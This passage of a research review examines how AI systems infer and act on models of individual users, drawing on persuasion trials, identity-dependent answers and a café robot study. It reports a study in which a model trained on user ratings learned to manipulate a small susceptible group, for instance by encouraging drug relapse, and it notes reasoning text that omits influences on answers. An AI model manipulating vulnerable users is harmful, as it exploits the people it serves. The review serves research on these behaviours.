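The result without any task is more informative. Someone who has pressed the same key eight times will probably press it again, and we can predict this without knowing what they want. This is behaviour reading, even though the forecast is about a particular person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and could be fitted to data that don't come from people. But Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than it predicted artificial players with matching statistics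 (64% against 35%), so what it had learned was at least specific to people.

Centaur can also generate whole sessions, basing each choice on the ones it has already made. In one two-option game, its simulated players scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) argues for judging Centaur by simulations like these, which are a harder test because an early mistake affects every later choice. The training data contained no ages, personalities or incomes, so anything Centaur represents about an individual must come from that person's choices.

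### Predicting one person's reactions

Forecasts for individuals are much less accurate than forecasts of averages. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested 27 language models on the social media reactions of 1,511 Serbian participants. The models' predictions of whether a person would like or dislike a post had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual reactions, where zero is chance and one is perfect. A conventional classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.36. The study concludes that the models' success came from the content of the posts and not from any ability to simulate individuals.

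That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the classifier had learned from examples of people's reactions, whereas the language models had only a description of the person. A better check would be to give a model the description of a different participant. If its predictions stayed just as accurate, it would not be using the description.

More information about a person doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on GPT-4o simulations of individuals based on interviews with them. In economic games about sharing and cooperation, the simulations' choices correlated with the real people's at only 0.03 to 0.12. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that such "digital twins" do not yet reproduce the views of the people they are supposed to copy.

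All of these forecasts were made at a researcher's request, but in ordinary use a chatbot would have to make them unprompted. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) propose letting the model write the user's next message after its own answer. If the model encodes anything about what its answer will lead to, that message should respond to the answer rather than just ask another question on the same topic. This is about as direct a test of a forecast as text allows. But a model might write a realistic complaint that its answer was too long and still write equally long answers afterward.

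### Persuasion with and without personal information

In persuasion trials, a system has to use what it has learned about a person, and researchers can measure the result. In a trial published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

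When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who did not have it. Without the information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. Human debaters given the same information did not benefit significantly from it.

A much larger study in *Science*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), found instead that personalisation made little difference to persuasion. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The conversations shifted attitudes by roughly nine points on a 100-point scale, but personalisation added less than one point. The researchers tried several methods of personalising, including extra training and putting facts about the participant in the model's instructions. Other changes increased persuasion far more, above all getting the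 models to include many factual claims in their replies, which also made those claims less accurate. An earlier trial by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, with 8,587 participants, likewise found that tailored political messages were on the whole no more persuasive than untailored ones.

The two main findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The 81% figure comes from comparing a personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it includes any other advantages GPT-4 may have had, such as writing faster or presenting more evidence. Hackenburg's figure comes from comparing language models with and without personalisation, which isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi's result was significant for one version of GPT-4 and not for the other, but this alone doesn't show that the two versions differed from each other.

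The size of the trials matters too. About 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the plausible range for the 81% ran from 26% to 161%. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a trial with 150 people in each group will reliably detect a difference of about eight points. To detect half a point, it would need about 39,000 in each group. If the true benefit of personalisation is under a point, a small trial will usually miss it, and any significant difference it does find will be far too large.

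Neither study shows that language models lack a user model, because the models in the impersonal condition still received everything the participant wrote. If someone argues that a carbon tax would ruin her bakery, a model can answer that point without a list of her demographics, and the list may add little. In Hackenburg's study, conversations were about 40% to 50% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. Some of this difference may come from answering people's actual objections, but a conversation also lets the model make more arguments.

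Good arguments may also work about equally well on most people, in which case even a perfect record of someone's traits would be of little use for choosing which argument to give them. If personalisation did help, it could work by matching arguments to types of people. A model that offers economic arguments to every Republican isn't foreseeing how a particular Republican will react. A trial would have to exclude this possibility by comparing people with the same profile but different beliefs, and checking whether the model chose arguments to suit those beliefs.

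### Learning which users reward manipulation

A system can also learn about people's reactions from training on their ratings. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 may have been only general agreeableness, but Marcus Williams and colleagues described a more revealing case in a 2024 paper on training language models with user feedback.

Researchers trained a small Llama model in simulated settings such as therapy-like conversations, travel bookings and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Some of these simulated users rated harmful replies highly, and the model learned to give such replies, for instance by encouraging someone with a drug addiction to use again.

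The researchers then lowered the share of users who rewarded manipulation. Even when that share was only 2%, the model learned to manipulate those users and behaved properly with most of the others. General agreeableness can't explain this, because the model treated the two groups differently.

A simple calculation shows how well it had to tell them apart. Suppose a manipulative reply gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If the model manipulates everybody, its average rating changes by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Now suppose it reacts to a cue that appears in 90% of susceptible users' messages and 1% of other people's. The change is

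0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ +0.008,

so training will favour manipulation slightly. If the cue appears in 2% of other people's messages, the result is already negative. With ratings like these, the habit can only survive if the model's cue is very specific to susceptible users.

The model therefore learned to distinguish users by how they would react, and chose its replies accordingly. It may have done this by something close to forecasting their reactions, or by following a rule that links certain phrases to certain replies. For example, a model could learn to agree with anyone who writes "you're the only one who understands me" without estimating how lonely that person is or what rating they will give. The simulated users came from written descriptions, so the susceptible ones may have sounded more alike than real people would.

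One could tell these explanations apart by changing how a user reacts without changing how she writes. For example, a user who sounds desperate for approval might say that she wants blunt criticism and rate flattery poorly. A model that predicts her reaction should stop flattering her, while one that follows a rule of flattering people who sound desperate should continue.

### When the user's identity changes the answer

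Chatbots also adjust their answers without being asked. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. They told the models who the user was by putting an email address and a short note about the person into the files of Claude Code, a programming tool.

The average differences were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with famous people in AI than with ordinary users, and 5.0 points lower with Amanda Askell. Some individual differences were larger on requests that might or might not be harmful. Claude's replies questioned Askell's motives 7.3 points less often than an ordinary user's. They questioned the motives of Emily Bender, first author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, 14 points more often and gave her real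 help 13 points less often.

Only the identity differed between tasks, so it must have caused these changes. Invented people with the same employers as the famous ones produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains only part of the effect. But Bender's name often appears in texts that criticise chatbots, and that association may produce a wary tone even if the model has no expectation of what Bender would do with the answer. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, they found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

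The models' written reasoning was little help in finding the cause. With Claude, it mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found similar omissions when models adopted preferences from a user's simulated emails and notes. The paper avoids calling this concealment. A network's reasoning text is itself an output, and it may not list every influence on the answer.

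Holmov and colleagues removed the influence of names and wording by leaving a harmful request unchanged and editing only the Llama model's internal record of the user's intent, from "adversarial" towards "benign". The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Editing its record of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change of the same size.

This is good evidence that an internal state, and not the wording alone, affects the answer, but it is less clear that the state is about the user. The directions for intent, trust, tolerance of errors and hostility were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. More than half of the conversations used to find them were prompts designed to get harmful answers. In such data, people with bad intentions are mostly those who make harmful requests, so the edit may partly have made the request itself look harmless.

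An August 2026 experiment with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 tested when such inferences affect advice. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards what each user earned, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second.

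Gemini may have worked out these incomes only when asked. Even if it had them earlier, ignoring them was reasonable, because what a job should pay doesn't depend on how rich the applicant is. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a system has no record of its user. Book recommendations did change, with more romance for a cheerful request with an emoji and more science fiction and thrillers for a blunt one. The models also tended to describe the cheerful user as a woman, but they could have matched the books to the tone of the message without guessing the user's gender.

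The experimenter suspects that post-training discourages models from using such guesses where it would look like discrimination but allows it where it would look like good service. If so, the same record could affect one reply but not the next. Smaller models used such guesses with less restraint. When steering raised a user's recorded social class, three of them recommended salaries 141% higher on average.

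### A robot in a café

Bu and colleagues sent a rubbish bin on wheels through a university café at lunchtime on five days. It approached people 106 times, and on 42 of those occasions someone threw something away. Others looked away or went on with their conversations. A researcher sitting in a corner controlled the robot with a joystick and deliberately steered it toward people who seemed busy.

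The researchers used the video model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, afterwards, when they replayed recordings of 30 encounters to a two-stage system. A simple detector first flagged moments when someone glanced towards the robot or the robot came within 1.2 metres of a person. Gemini then received a short clip of each moment, described what the person was doing, judged whether they wanted to interact, and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or wait for a clearer sign.

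An expert judged Gemini's descriptions right in 60% of the 108 clips that began with a glance, and its choices right in 73% to 74%, depending on how the researchers combined its answers. Gemini therefore made the right choice from a wrong description in at least 14 clips. It may have identified the person's general attitude but got a detail wrong, or the right choice may have been easy to guess. Bu and colleagues did not compare it with a simple rule, such as "wait unless someone holds out rubbish". The expert had also helped to label the original recordings and could see Gemini's output while judging its choices. Nobody asked the café's customers what they had wanted.

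Gemini only judged recordings, so its choices could not affect what anyone did next, and the study doesn't show whether it would adjust to people's reactions. The system's design would also have made adjusting difficult. Customers who had dismissed the robot with a glance sometimes did so again when it kept coming, which gives a robot a second chance to recognize the dismissal. But the system judged each clip separately, so it could not take into account that the same person had already dismissed the robot.
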